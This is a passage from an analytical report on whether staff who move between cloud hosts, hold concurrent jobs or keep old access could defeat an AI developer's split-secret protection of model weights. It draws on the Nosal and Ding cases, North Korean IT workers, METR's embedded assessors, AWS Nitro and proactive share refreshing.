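Korn/Ferry cancelled Nosal's login in December 2004, and Christian's and Jacobson's when they left. But the new business needed Searcher, Korn/Ferry's database of more than a million executives, with their salaries, careers and contact details. Christian and Jacobson had downloaded some of it before leaving. For the rest, they went to Jacqueline Froehlich-L'Heureaux, Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed at Korn/Ferry at his request. She lent them her password, and they used it to download from Searcher three times between April and July 2005.

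A jury convicted Nosal on three counts of computer crime, two of trade secret theft and one of conspiracy. The trial court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, a $60,000 fine and about $828,000 in restitution, according to the law firm Proskauer's note on the case, *United States v. Nosal, 2016 WL 3608752 (9th Cir. 2016)* (2016). On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions two to one but sent part of the restitution back for review.

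The appeal was decided under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law that prosecutors later used against Paige Thompson. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization", and Nosal argued that his former assistant had authorised the logins by sharing her password. The majority held that only Korn/Ferry could give permission. The Ninth Circuit wrote that once an employer has clearly withdrawn someone's access, that "closes both the front door and the back door", so a former employee cannot get back in by borrowing a current employee's login.

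Judge Reinhardt, dissenting in *United States v. Nosal*, thought this would turn ordinary people into criminals, such as a wife who pays a bill with the banking password her husband gave her, although the bank forbids sharing it, or a retired employee who borrows a former colleague's password to find a file the colleague needs for a meeting. He would have let either the computer's owner or the account holder give permission, and he compared Nosal's associates to visitors whom a houseguest had invited in. The majority replied that the law required Nosal to have acted knowingly and with intent to defraud, which would protect families who share passwords. But Reinhardt pointed out that a neighbouring part of the act uses the same words without requiring intent to defraud.

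The law professor Orin Kerr took a middle position in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, writing that the majority had reached the right result on these facts but that its analysis was less helpful than it could have been. Nosal's lawyers, Schmidt, Riordan and colleagues (2017), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the same conduct would not be a crime under the approach of two other federal appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its many datacenters. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts, so the lawyers had an interest in making this one look wide, and neither of the two courts had ruled on a borrowed password. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal.

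For a host, the searches Froehlich-L'Heureaux could have run for her former colleagues matter as much as the password she lent them. She was allowed to use Searcher, and according to Reinhardt, she lent the password because that was easier than having them explain how to find what they wanted. He wrote that if she had followed step-by-step directions from them instead, nobody would have broken the computer-crime law. Trade secret law might still have applied, but Korn/Ferry's logs would have shown an assistant using her own account from her own desk.

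Korn/Ferry had done what offboarding requires, at least for these accounts. Telling staff when a colleague leaves would have made no difference either, because Froehlich-L'Heureaux knew the others had gone. The remaining precautions apply to people who stay. A login that requires a hardware key is harder to lend than a password, and a download limit reduces how much someone can take through one account. For something as valuable as a share, a host can require two employees to approve each access, so a former employee would need both to cooperate.

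Korn/Ferry learned of Nosal's business from an outsider. Brooks Pierce's *Ninth Circuit Interprets Without Authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that an email from an unidentified person in March 2005 led the firm to investigate. All three borrowed logins came after that email.

### Knowledge that flows back to the old employer

Nosal's assistant had worked for him and was joining his new business, so her case shows how much can pass between people with close ties, but not how much usually passes between ordinary former colleagues. Economists have looked for evidence of ordinary ties in patent citations, which they also used to study what companies learn from new recruits. This time they looked for knowledge passing from the recruit's new workplace back to the old one.

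Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, studied inventors who moved to a new area and then applied for patents there. People in the old area cited those patents about 50% more than they would have if the inventor had never lived there. The inventions came after the move, so the inventor could not have passed on the knowledge before leaving. Much of the effect came from people who had worked for the same institution, and Agrawal and colleagues attributed it to personal relationships rather than to any company system for sharing knowledge. The effect was nearly twice as large between different technical fields as within one field, perhaps because people in the same field hear of each other's work anyway.

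Unlike that study, which compared places, Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, compared companies, which is closer to the case of two cloud providers. They used patents to trace 450 moves by inventors among 154 semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1994. If an engineer leaves company A for company B and A then starts citing B's patents more often, A has not learned from having the engineer on its staff, because the engineer now works at B. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also allowed for staff moving from B to A, alliances between the two companies, the similarity of their technology and how often A had cited B before.

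When companies A and B were in different regions, losing an inventor to B raised A's citations of B by about 25%. The average pair had about 0.6 citations a year, so the increase for such a pair would be about one more citation every seven years. Companies that exchange staff probably cite each other more than the average pair does.

When both companies were in the same region, losing an inventor had no significant effect. Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest that neighbouring companies already have so many other channels, such as meetings, shared suppliers and mutual acquaintances, that one more makes little difference. The finding is therefore not reassuring for a developer whose hosts recruit in the same city. Over a third of the companies they studied were in the San Francisco Bay Area. They quote an executive at the chipmaker National Semiconductor, who said in a 1984 book that people in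 the industry all knew each other because they had all worked together at some point.

The regional contrast is less secure than the main result. Three further tests followed the same pairs of companies over time. Losing an inventor still raised citations in two of them and had no significant effect in the third, but none clearly confirmed that distance mattered. The study also cannot show that former colleagues talked to each other. A's engineers may simply have started reading B's patents because someone they respected had gone to work there. Corredoira and Rosenkopf were also puzzled that losing an inventor raised citations about as much as hiring one did, even though a company that hires gets both the person and the person's contacts.

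A later study, *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012), appears to contradict these findings. It followed 9,483 leading American life scientists, about 30% of whom moved at least 50 miles to another institution, and matched each mover's earlier papers and patents with similar ones by scientists who stayed. After a move, other researchers' papers from the old area cited the scientist's earlier papers about as often as before, but new patents from the old area cited the scientist's earlier patents less.

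The two results can both be true, because Azoulay and colleagues compared people who left with people who stayed, whereas Agrawal and colleagues compared people who left with people who had never been there. A tie that weakens when someone moves away can still carry more knowledge than would flow without it. The studies also counted different citations, one to old work and the other to new work.

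Like the studies of recruits, these studies cover only published inventions. An engineer can tell a former colleague about a new patent without breaking a promise, but might refuse to say how the company's emergency access works. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that technical knowledge passes between old friends for years, but weak evidence that secrets do.

### Whether ties make collusion likelier

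The distrust that is supposed to keep hosts from colluding is weaker between friends. Two people who worked together for five years have much less reason to fear that one will report the other. They also have each other's private phone numbers, and a call between them looks like any other personal call. A former teammate trying to recruit an administrator at a rival host may already know who has access and whether that person might be willing, which a stranger would first have to find out.

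When colleagues move together, they create more ties between the two companies. If one engineer leaves a team of 12 for another host, 11 pairs of former teammates connect the companies. If three leave together, as the Stargate leaders did for Meta, there are 27 pairs. People who leave together can also encourage one another in a scheme that each would have been too nervous to begin alone. Nosal's group worked in this way, with three people outside Korn/Ferry and one who stayed behind.

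Nearly all ties between former colleagues are harmless. Tens of thousands of engineers have friends at competing companies, and very few ever steal anything, so a tie is very weak evidence that a particular person will.

Asking for help is also risky, because anyone the leaver asks could report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each friend has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, a 30% chance of reporting the request and a 65% chance of refusing and keeping quiet. A leaver who asks one friend after another until somebody either agrees or reports has only a one in seven chance of success. A thief using an old key avoids this risk because they don't have to ask anyone. The risk of being reported protects the provider less when the leaver chooses carefully. If a close friend has a 50% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting, the odds are ten to one in the leaver's favour. The protection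 also fails if the friend doesn't recognise the request as improper. For example, someone who would be shocked to be asked for a password may happily explain why the storage team had a bad week.

Personal ties between staff at different hosts can also protect customers. When a flaw affects a processor that several clouds use, an engineer who knows the right person at another cloud can warn them in minutes, while a message to a general security address may wait for days. The handwritten note that warned AWS about Capital One may have reached its security team through a former colleague of Thompson's. A host that banned its staff from talking to former colleagues would lose such warnings, and the staff most likely to obey would be those who meant no harm.

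Personal ties therefore probably make collusion between individuals somewhat more likely, mainly by making it easier to arrange, but it is very unlikely to begin with. Ties matter most when one close friend has enough access to reach a share alone.

### The auditors' cooling-off rule

A law addresses such ties in accounting. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, and companies often hire finance staff from the firm that audits them. The auditors may then have to question a friend who knows how they work and what they tend to miss. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer of the energy company Enron, had worked for its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

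Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The Securities and Exchange Commission later extended the rule to other people who oversee a company's financial reporting. The accountant may still take the job, but the accounting firm then can't do the audit, which gives both companies a reason to delay the move.

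Studies disagree on whether audits suffer when auditors join a client. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported more of the unusual accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift profits between years. These companies also more often only just met analysts' forecasts. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had links to the audit firm were more likely to receive a clean opinion. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign that companies that hired finance executives from their auditor manipulated their earnings more than others did.

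A clean audit opinion could mean that the auditors were lenient with a friend, or that a former auditor keeps better accounts. All three studies used data from before the act, so they can't show whether a one-year wait helps. A friendly auditor can do harm just by asking too few questions, while a friendly administrator at a cloud provider has to do something clearly forbidden. If the effect is hard to find in auditing, there is little reason to assume a large effect among cloud providers.

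A developer could still borrow the rule's design. Its contract with each host could bar anyone who had operator access at a competing cloud provider in the past year from administering the machines that hold its share. Engineers could change employers freely and would only have to work on other machines for a while, so the clause should be easier to defend in California than a non-compete. Like a year of paid leave, the delay would make their knowledge of the old host less current and give that host time to find forgotten credentials.

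The rule would be harder to enforce than the one for auditors. A listed company publicly names its auditor and senior executives, so outsiders can check who worked where. A developer can't see a host's staff list and would have to rely on the host's word or pay someone to inspect its records. If the clause named the other host, it would also reveal where the other share was, which the developer might want to keep secret. Naming every large provider would avoid this, but a neocloud that has hired most of its engineers from those providers might then have too few eligible staff to run the machines.

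A one-year cooling-off period also does not end a friendship. Nosal was being paid to stay out of the market for a year when his associates borrowed the assistant's password. A cooling-off rule would have covered Nosal, Christian and Jacobson, who no longer had their own logins, but not the assistant, who had never left the company.

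## Working for two organisations at once

Korn/Ferry could not have offboarded Nosal's assistant, because she still worked there. Hosts have the same problem with concurrent employment, when someone works for two organisations in the same period, openly or in secret.

An engineer who moves from one cloud provider to another keeps access to the first only if it failed to cancel that access. If a provider makes that mistake with one leaver in 20, an engineer who moves has a 5% chance of holding working logins at both, whereas one who works for both at once is certain to hold them. Key rotation doesn't remove this access if the job requires the key, because the provider gives its current staff the new one. An engineer who works for both also keeps an up-to-date knowledge of both systems.

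Offboarding begins when someone resigns. A person who works for two organisations at once may not resign from either for years, so neither employer has an occasion to review their accounts or recent downloads.

Many people hold two roles openly. In a secondment, one organisation lends an employee to another. For example, a host may send an engineer to help a large customer set up its cluster. An adviser may give one company a day a month while working full-time for a second. An embedded assessor works inside an AI developer on behalf of an outside body that checks the developer's safety. In each case, both organisations can know about the other role and limit what the person can access. If the second job is secret, at least one employer sets the person's permissions without taking it into account.

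### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding was still a Google engineer when he copied its files on AI infrastructure. Google had hired him in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing datacenters. He first uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, according to the first indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. On June 13, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and met investors on that company's behalf. By the end of May 2023, he had founded and was running his own company. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the two companies as Rongshu and Zhisuan.

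Google used software meant to stop confidential files from leaving its network. Ding pasted text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that pasting the text removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

In March 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding had stolen more than 500 files. They raised the count to more than 1,000 in February 2025, when the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced new charges. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's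 descriptions mention no model weights and no shares of a split secret. Ding's copies were a form of retained knowledge that might help someone build a rival datacenter or find their way around Google's.

Google took about 19 months to discover the uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, its security staff questioned Ding in early December 2023 about a separate upload he had made from China. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material, much as xAI says Li later did. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of his own company. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

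Ding's second job exposed him only because he had promoted it in public. Someone working quietly for another host would have no reason to promote the job on stage. Prosecutors also alleged that in December 2023 Ding let another Google employee scan his badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work there while he was in China. The colleague may not have known that this helped to hide his absence.

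On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyer had argued that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The Justice Department cited his statements to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

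Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on August 20 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. Chhabria found that the evidence merely suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

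On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that five Chinese entities are on the list.

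Ding's case is good evidence that a hyperscaler with a large security team can overlook an employee's second job for more than a year. But nothing in these accounts suggests that either Chinese company hosted a share of anyone's secret, so he did not connect two hosts in the way that would defeat secret sharing.

### Soham Parekh and North Korean IT workers

On July 2, 2025, Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, warned on the social network X that an engineer in India named Soham Parekh was working for three or four start-ups at the same time. Doshi said he had fired Parekh in his first week. Other start-up founders replied that they had also hired or interviewed him. The next day, Parekh admitted on the technology talk show TBPN that he had held several jobs at once and said he had needed the money.

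The founders mainly complained about missed work and excuses, so the case is not evidence that people with several jobs steal data. But it illustrates how little one employer can see. Each company knew only that a promising engineer kept missing deadlines, until Doshi's post led them to compare experiences.

North Korea places workers in foreign companies on a much larger scale. Its government sends programmers abroad, many to China and Russia, where they take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities and hand over most of their pay. A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. An accomplice in the United States often runs a laptop farm, a house or office full of computers that employers have posted to their supposed new staff. The workers control these laptops from abroad, so they appear to be logging in from an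 American address.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and said North Korean workers in the schemes had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. The following month, a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm from her Arizona home, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme involved jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

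Cloud companies say they have blocked many of these workers. Stephen Schmidt, by then Amazon's chief security officer, wrote in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024 and had detected 27% more such applications each quarter that year. Microsoft said in June 2025 that it had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts created by North Korean IT workers.

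Amazon's figure doesn't show how many applicants it missed. If its screening stopped 1,800 and caught 99% of such applicants, about 18 got through; if it caught 95%, about 95 did. At least one did get in, a systems administrator hired through a contractor. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Amazon had caught the administrator, whose keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive. The delay would normally be much shorter for someone working in the United States.

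Most of these workers seem to want wages, and many do the job they were hired for. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it after being found out. A worker placed to earn a salary could also receive new orders after learning that the employer holds something worth more than the salary.

Suppose one man, working from a rented flat abroad, administers storage at one host as "Daniel" and at another as "Michael". If each host holds one share of a secret and any two shares are enough to reconstruct it, he may be able to copy both. Each host's logs show an employee doing permitted work from his own account, and neither host can tell from its own records that Daniel and Michael are the same man. The evidence that connects them might be a shared delivery address for their laptops, a bank account that receives both salaries, or a face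 that two recruiters would recognise.

Someone who works for both hosts could cause both to fail. A team can be harder to find than one person with two jobs. If Daniel and Michael are different people who report to the same manager, each has only one employer, so a search for people with two jobs would miss them. The manager could still order both to copy their shares.

A host that catches Daniel may also prefer to dismiss him quietly, since few cloud providers want customers to know that they hired an impostor. The other host would then have no warning about Michael. But most IT jobs give no access to customers' stored data, so a worker hired to build web pages would still have to get past the host's internal controls to reach that data.

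### Multichain's servers

A single person can also control key holders that appear to be separate. Multichain was a bridge between blockchains, like Ronin's. It used multi-party computation to divide its signing keys among servers called nodes, so that a group of nodes had to cooperate to approve a withdrawal. Users could reasonably have believed that a thief would need to compromise several independent operators.

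In a statement on July 14, 2023, Multichain's team said that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on May 21 and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. When the team contacted the node operators, it learned that their access to the servers no longer worked. All the node servers had reportedly been running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. About a week before the statement, someone had withdrawn more than $125 million, according to an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis.

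Multichain's team had a reason to blame a chief executive who could not reply, and its statement does not establish who took the money. If the statement is accurate, though, having several nodes gave little protection. Whoever controls a cloud account can usually replace its users' logins, copy its disks and start or stop its machines, so an attacker who took over Zhaojun's account would have needed no help from the people who were supposed to run the nodes.

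One person could also control accounts at several clouds, as in Dauterman and colleagues' backup example. An AI developer can check for this by finding out who owns each account, who pays the bill and whose email address or phone can reset the password. A list of the companies and people nominally operating the machines would not have revealed the problem at Multichain.

### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

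AI developers have recently begun giving outside assessors much of the access their own staff have. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six team members received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

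OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The access seems narrower than at Anthropic, though the agreed scope could be broad. Neither arrangement necessarily lets an assessor copy model weights, which many employees of an AI developer can't do either.

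If the same METR employees worked inside both companies, they would have live access to two competitors. METR's public rules separate one project from another, but they don't say whether one researcher can take part in projects at two developers. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which describes METR's practice in February, before either arrangement began, limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved. Only those researchers can use the model or see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename even among themselves.

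METR treats its relationships with AI developers as confidential, and its staff use code names such as "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the company. This makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it harder for a colleague to notice that someone is working for two rivals.

The assessors learn things that would interest a competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions keep this information out of the published report, but the assessors still know it. If one of them also worked for OpenAI, Anthropic would have to trust that person not to share it there.

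Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models. These conditions reduce the temptation to write a flattering report. They do less to prevent information from passing between companies, because someone with no financial interest in either can still make a careless remark.

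The two METR roles pose less risk to a split secret than jobs at two hosts would. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own models, so a person with access to both companies might reach two different secrets, but not two shares of the same one. The risk would be greater if an assessor worked inside two of the hosts, or had access to one developer's accounts at every host where it kept a share. METR has also worked on risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Amazon. Google and Amazon both run clouds, but assessing a company's models needn't involve any access to its customers' data.

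An assessor that several companies trust is also a shared target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Anthropic probably reduces this risk by issuing its own equipment, because a break-in at METR doesn't expose material that stays on Anthropic's laptops.

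Disclosure is therefore useful, although it doesn't take away anyone's access. Because Anthropic knows who the six are and whom they work for, it can restrict their permissions, watch their accounts and end their access on an agreed date. It can also ask METR to keep them away from OpenAI. Google could take none of these steps in response to Ding's second job until it knew about it.

### Checks for a second job

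The simplest check is for a host to require staff to declare any outside work each year and get approval for work that conflicts with their job. This will catch people who forgot to mention an advisory role or didn't realise that it mattered. Someone like Ding would lie, but the false declaration would give the host a clear reason to dismiss him if it found out.

Employers can also check payroll records. Many send details of their staff to The Work Number, a database run by the US credit-reporting company Equifax. In 2022 Equifax used it to check its own workforce and dismissed 24 people for holding second jobs. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US employer must normally get a worker's written permission before obtaining this kind of report from an outside agency. The records would have been little use against Ding, whose other companies were in China, and they can miss people who work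 as contractors or under a false name.

Detecting false identities needs different checks. A host can require new staff to collect their laptops in person. It can also compare the face on a video call with an identity document, and look for remote-control software or slow keystrokes. It has to apply these checks to everyone in a given job, because singling out applicants with Korean or Chinese names could break laws against discrimination and would miss the many North Korean workers who use American identities.

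Two hosts could find shared staff by comparing their employee lists, but each list contains private information that the other host has no right to see. Scrambling the entries offers little protection if they are US Social Security numbers. There are at most a billion of these, so a computer that scrambles 10 million a second could try them all and find the matches in under two minutes. A cryptographic method called private set intersection is safer because it lets each host learn which entries appear on both lists and little about the others. It would find an engineer who used the same identity at both hosts, but not Daniel and Michael, unless the hosts also compared details such as bank accounts and delivery addresses.

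The law often protects second jobs, most of which are harmless. Under a 2019 EU directive on working conditions, employers may not forbid staff to work for someone else outside their agreed hours, though countries may allow restrictions on objective grounds, such as protecting business secrets or avoiding conflicts of interest. Washington State generally bars employers from forbidding second jobs to people who earn less than twice the minimum wage, which could include some junior datacenter staff. European data protection law also bars employers from collecting more personal information than they need, so constant monitoring of every employee would be hard to defend.

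These limits favour a narrow check. A host with 50,000 employees would struggle to justify comparing all of them with a competitor's staff, but perhaps 40 administer the machines that hold a particular share. The host could ask those 40 to agree to a comparison as a condition of that assignment, and reassign anyone who refused, without penalty. An auditor who compared the two hosts' lists would learn where both shares are and whom to approach for them. The hosts could avoid giving the lists to an auditor by using private set intersection, but each would still learn that the other was involved.

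## Whether shared staff can defeat a split secret

If a developer gives one share to AWS and the other to Azure, collusion between the two is "unlikely in practice", according to Li and Zhang. But people who move from one host to the other might defeat the split without either company agreeing to anything. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. Some people with privileged access at one host later work at another.
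2. Some of them keep access to the first host, knowledge of its systems or personal ties there.
3. What they keep is enough to obtain a share.
4. They obtain enough shares while the shares still fit together.

All four conditions have to be true of the same person, or of a few people who cooperate. It isn't enough that one engineer changes jobs, a second keeps a password and a third wants to steal a model.

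### How many people make the move

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at one host can access customers' stored data. If 15% of them leave each year and 5% of those leavers join the host that holds the other share, an average of 1.5 people make that move each year. The chance that nobody makes it is about 22% in a given year, but only about 0.25% over four years. Moves in the opposite direction add to the total.

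The number of privileged staff matters a great deal. If only 20 people could reach the data, and they left at the same rates, there would be a 55% chance that none of them joined the other host within four years. A host can't stop its engineers from changing jobs, but it can give fewer of them access. A developer could reasonably ask each host how many people have access before giving it a share.

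The real rates are unknown, but for two large providers that recruit from each other, the first premise is very likely to be true.

### What they keep and what it opens

Nearly everyone who leaves a cloud provider keeps some knowledge and a few friends there. Far fewer probably keep working credentials, but nobody has measured how many do.

However, a former employee can't open a share with knowledge alone, and using a personal tie requires a friend with the right permissions to help, knowingly or not. Only a working credential with enough permissions lets the former employee act alone, as the engineer at Coupang did with a stolen signing key. The argument's second premise is therefore almost certainly true of knowledge, while its third is most convincing for access. Anyone who treats access, knowledge and personal ties as one kind of "link" between hosts will overestimate the danger.

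The leaver also needs the share at the new host. A new job there may come with operator access, but this helps only if it covers the machines that hold the share. At 1.5 moves a year, many of the people who move will work on something else, and some hosts try to ensure that no job gives that access.

### Hosts that lock out their own staff

A cloud provider usually divides each physical server among several customers with a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor controls the whole server's memory, so on an ordinary system an administrator who can log in to it can see what customers are doing. In 2017 AWS launched the Nitro System, which has no such login. It combines special hardware with a small hypervisor.

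AWS states that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to these servers or read customers' memory or encrypted disks. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands. The system checks and logs each command, and none returns customer data. As a result, AWS engineers sometimes can't investigate a rare fault on the server where it happened, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

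In late 2022, AWS hired the British security company NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC Group "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would undermine AWS's claims. One of those claims is that no employee can put code directly on the servers, which run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

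If the claims are accurate, a former AWS administrator with a credential that AWS forgot to revoke might be able to restart a developer's server, but could not read the share on it. NCC Group's review of the architecture is fairly good evidence for the design, although AWS paid for it, but weaker evidence about how AWS runs the system day to day. Some employees must still write, test and sign the software, and a dishonest group of them might be able to add a way in. The design therefore reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but not to zero.

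AWS has since tried to reduce that trust further. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), the company describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory on servers with its Graviton5 processor. AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof about every possible behaviour of a program, to show that one customer's private data stays hidden from anyone unauthorised. The proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, both work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs, which would be better evidence than a summary of them.

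These guarantees don't automatically cover a cloud provider's other services. The Nitro claims concern rented servers and the disks attached to them, so a developer that keeps its share in a separate file-storage service needs evidence about that service. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), AWS commissioned another review to examine how its managed Kubernetes service keeps AWS employees away from customer content.

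Other providers offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's memory so that the host's software can't read it. But researchers with physical access to the machines have broken such protections. To do the same, a former employee would first have to get back into the datacenter or find a technician there who would help.

When the threshold requires both shares, one host that locks out its own staff is enough to stop operators from using their access to get the secret. Suppose an engineer moves from a neocloud to AWS and keeps a working login at the neocloud. The engineer may be able to copy the neocloud's share, but the new job doesn't provide access to the share at AWS. The two hosts don't need to be equally strict, though the developer would be wise not to depend entirely on AWS's design being perfect.

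None of this stops someone who has the customer's credentials. Paige Thompson and Sudhish Ramesh both entered AWS customers' systems after Nitro's launch, using the customers' own access permissions, which AWS's servers are supposed to obey. AWS does sell a feature, Nitro Enclaves, that also isolates a program from the customer's own staff. The customer can check which software is running inside the enclave before sending it any data. A developer could keep its share of a key in an enclave that releases the share only to approved software, but the developer would still have to decide who may approve that software.

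### Refreshing the shares

A developer can make old copies of a share useless by rotating the shares. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995) how the hosts can do this themselves, without anyone rebuilding the secret.

A simplified version for two hosts starts from the earlier shares of 37, which were 82 and 56 modulo 101. The first host draws a random number, say 50, adds it to its share and sends it to the second host, which subtracts it from its own share. The second host draws 30, adds it to its share and sends it to the first, which subtracts it. The first host now has 82 + 50 − 30 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101, and the second has 56 − 50 + 30 = 36.

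The new shares, 1 and 36, still add up to 37. But someone who copied the old share, 82, and later gets the new share, 36, ends up with a total of 118, which is 17 modulo 101 rather than 37.

With Shamir's method, each host picks a random curve whose height at position zero is zero, and the hosts add all these curves to the old one. This changes every share but not the secret, which is the height at position zero.

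Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. A thief has all five years to collect enough shares if the hosts never refresh them, but only a single week if the hosts refresh them weekly.

Refreshing the shares blocks one of the simplest ways for someone who changes jobs to reconstruct the secret. Suppose an engineer copies a share on the last day at one host and starts work at the other a month later. The hosts have refreshed the shares about four times by then, so the copy no longer matches anything at the new host. A cooling-off rule of even a few months would make this protection more reliable by guaranteeing a gap between the two periods of access.

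Hosts that don't erase their old shares weaken this protection. If each host keeps backups for 30 days, a thief can match an old share with one from the other host's backups, and the one-week window grows to about five weeks. An intruder inside a host during a refresh can also see both that host's old and new shares, so Herzberg and colleagues count the host as compromised in both periods.

The hosts also need to replace the keys they use to identify themselves to each other. Someone who has copied a host's private key can impersonate that host while the key remains valid, and might take part in the next refresh in its place. An engineer who left with such a key would be a much greater threat than one who left with a share.

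Refreshing the shares doesn't help against someone with live access to both hosts. They can copy 1 from the first host and 36 from the second on the same afternoon, and copy the new pair next week. People with this access include an engineer whose old login still works, someone who secretly works for both hosts, and a developer's employee with accounts at each. A leaver whose friend will fetch the current share from the old host is in nearly the same position. The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on whether the leaver's access at the two hosts overlaps in time.

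Herzberg and colleagues also assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the hosts in any period, so their method's guarantees don't cover the compromise of one host out of two. The compromised host could send the other a false correction. The shares would then no longer add up to 37, and there would be no honest majority to identify the faulty host. With three hosts and a threshold of two, the scheme can tolerate one compromised host. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, address refreshing shares when most of the holders are dishonest.

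Refreshing the shares of very large files is a research problem, which *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data* (Subbiah and Blough, 2005) addresses. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills 2 terabytes, and each share is at least that big. In the simple method, each host sends 2 terabytes of random numbers to the other. This takes about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction. If each host charged 5 cents per gigabyte sent, a refresh would cost $200, and weekly refreshes would cost about $10,000 a year.

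A company that trains such models can afford that, but each host also has to rewrite its whole share and erase every old copy. If the developer instead encrypts the weights and splits only the key, the encrypted weights can stay where they are, and the hosts have to refresh just 32 bytes for a typical 256-bit key. They could do so every hour using almost no resources.

### The common-cause model

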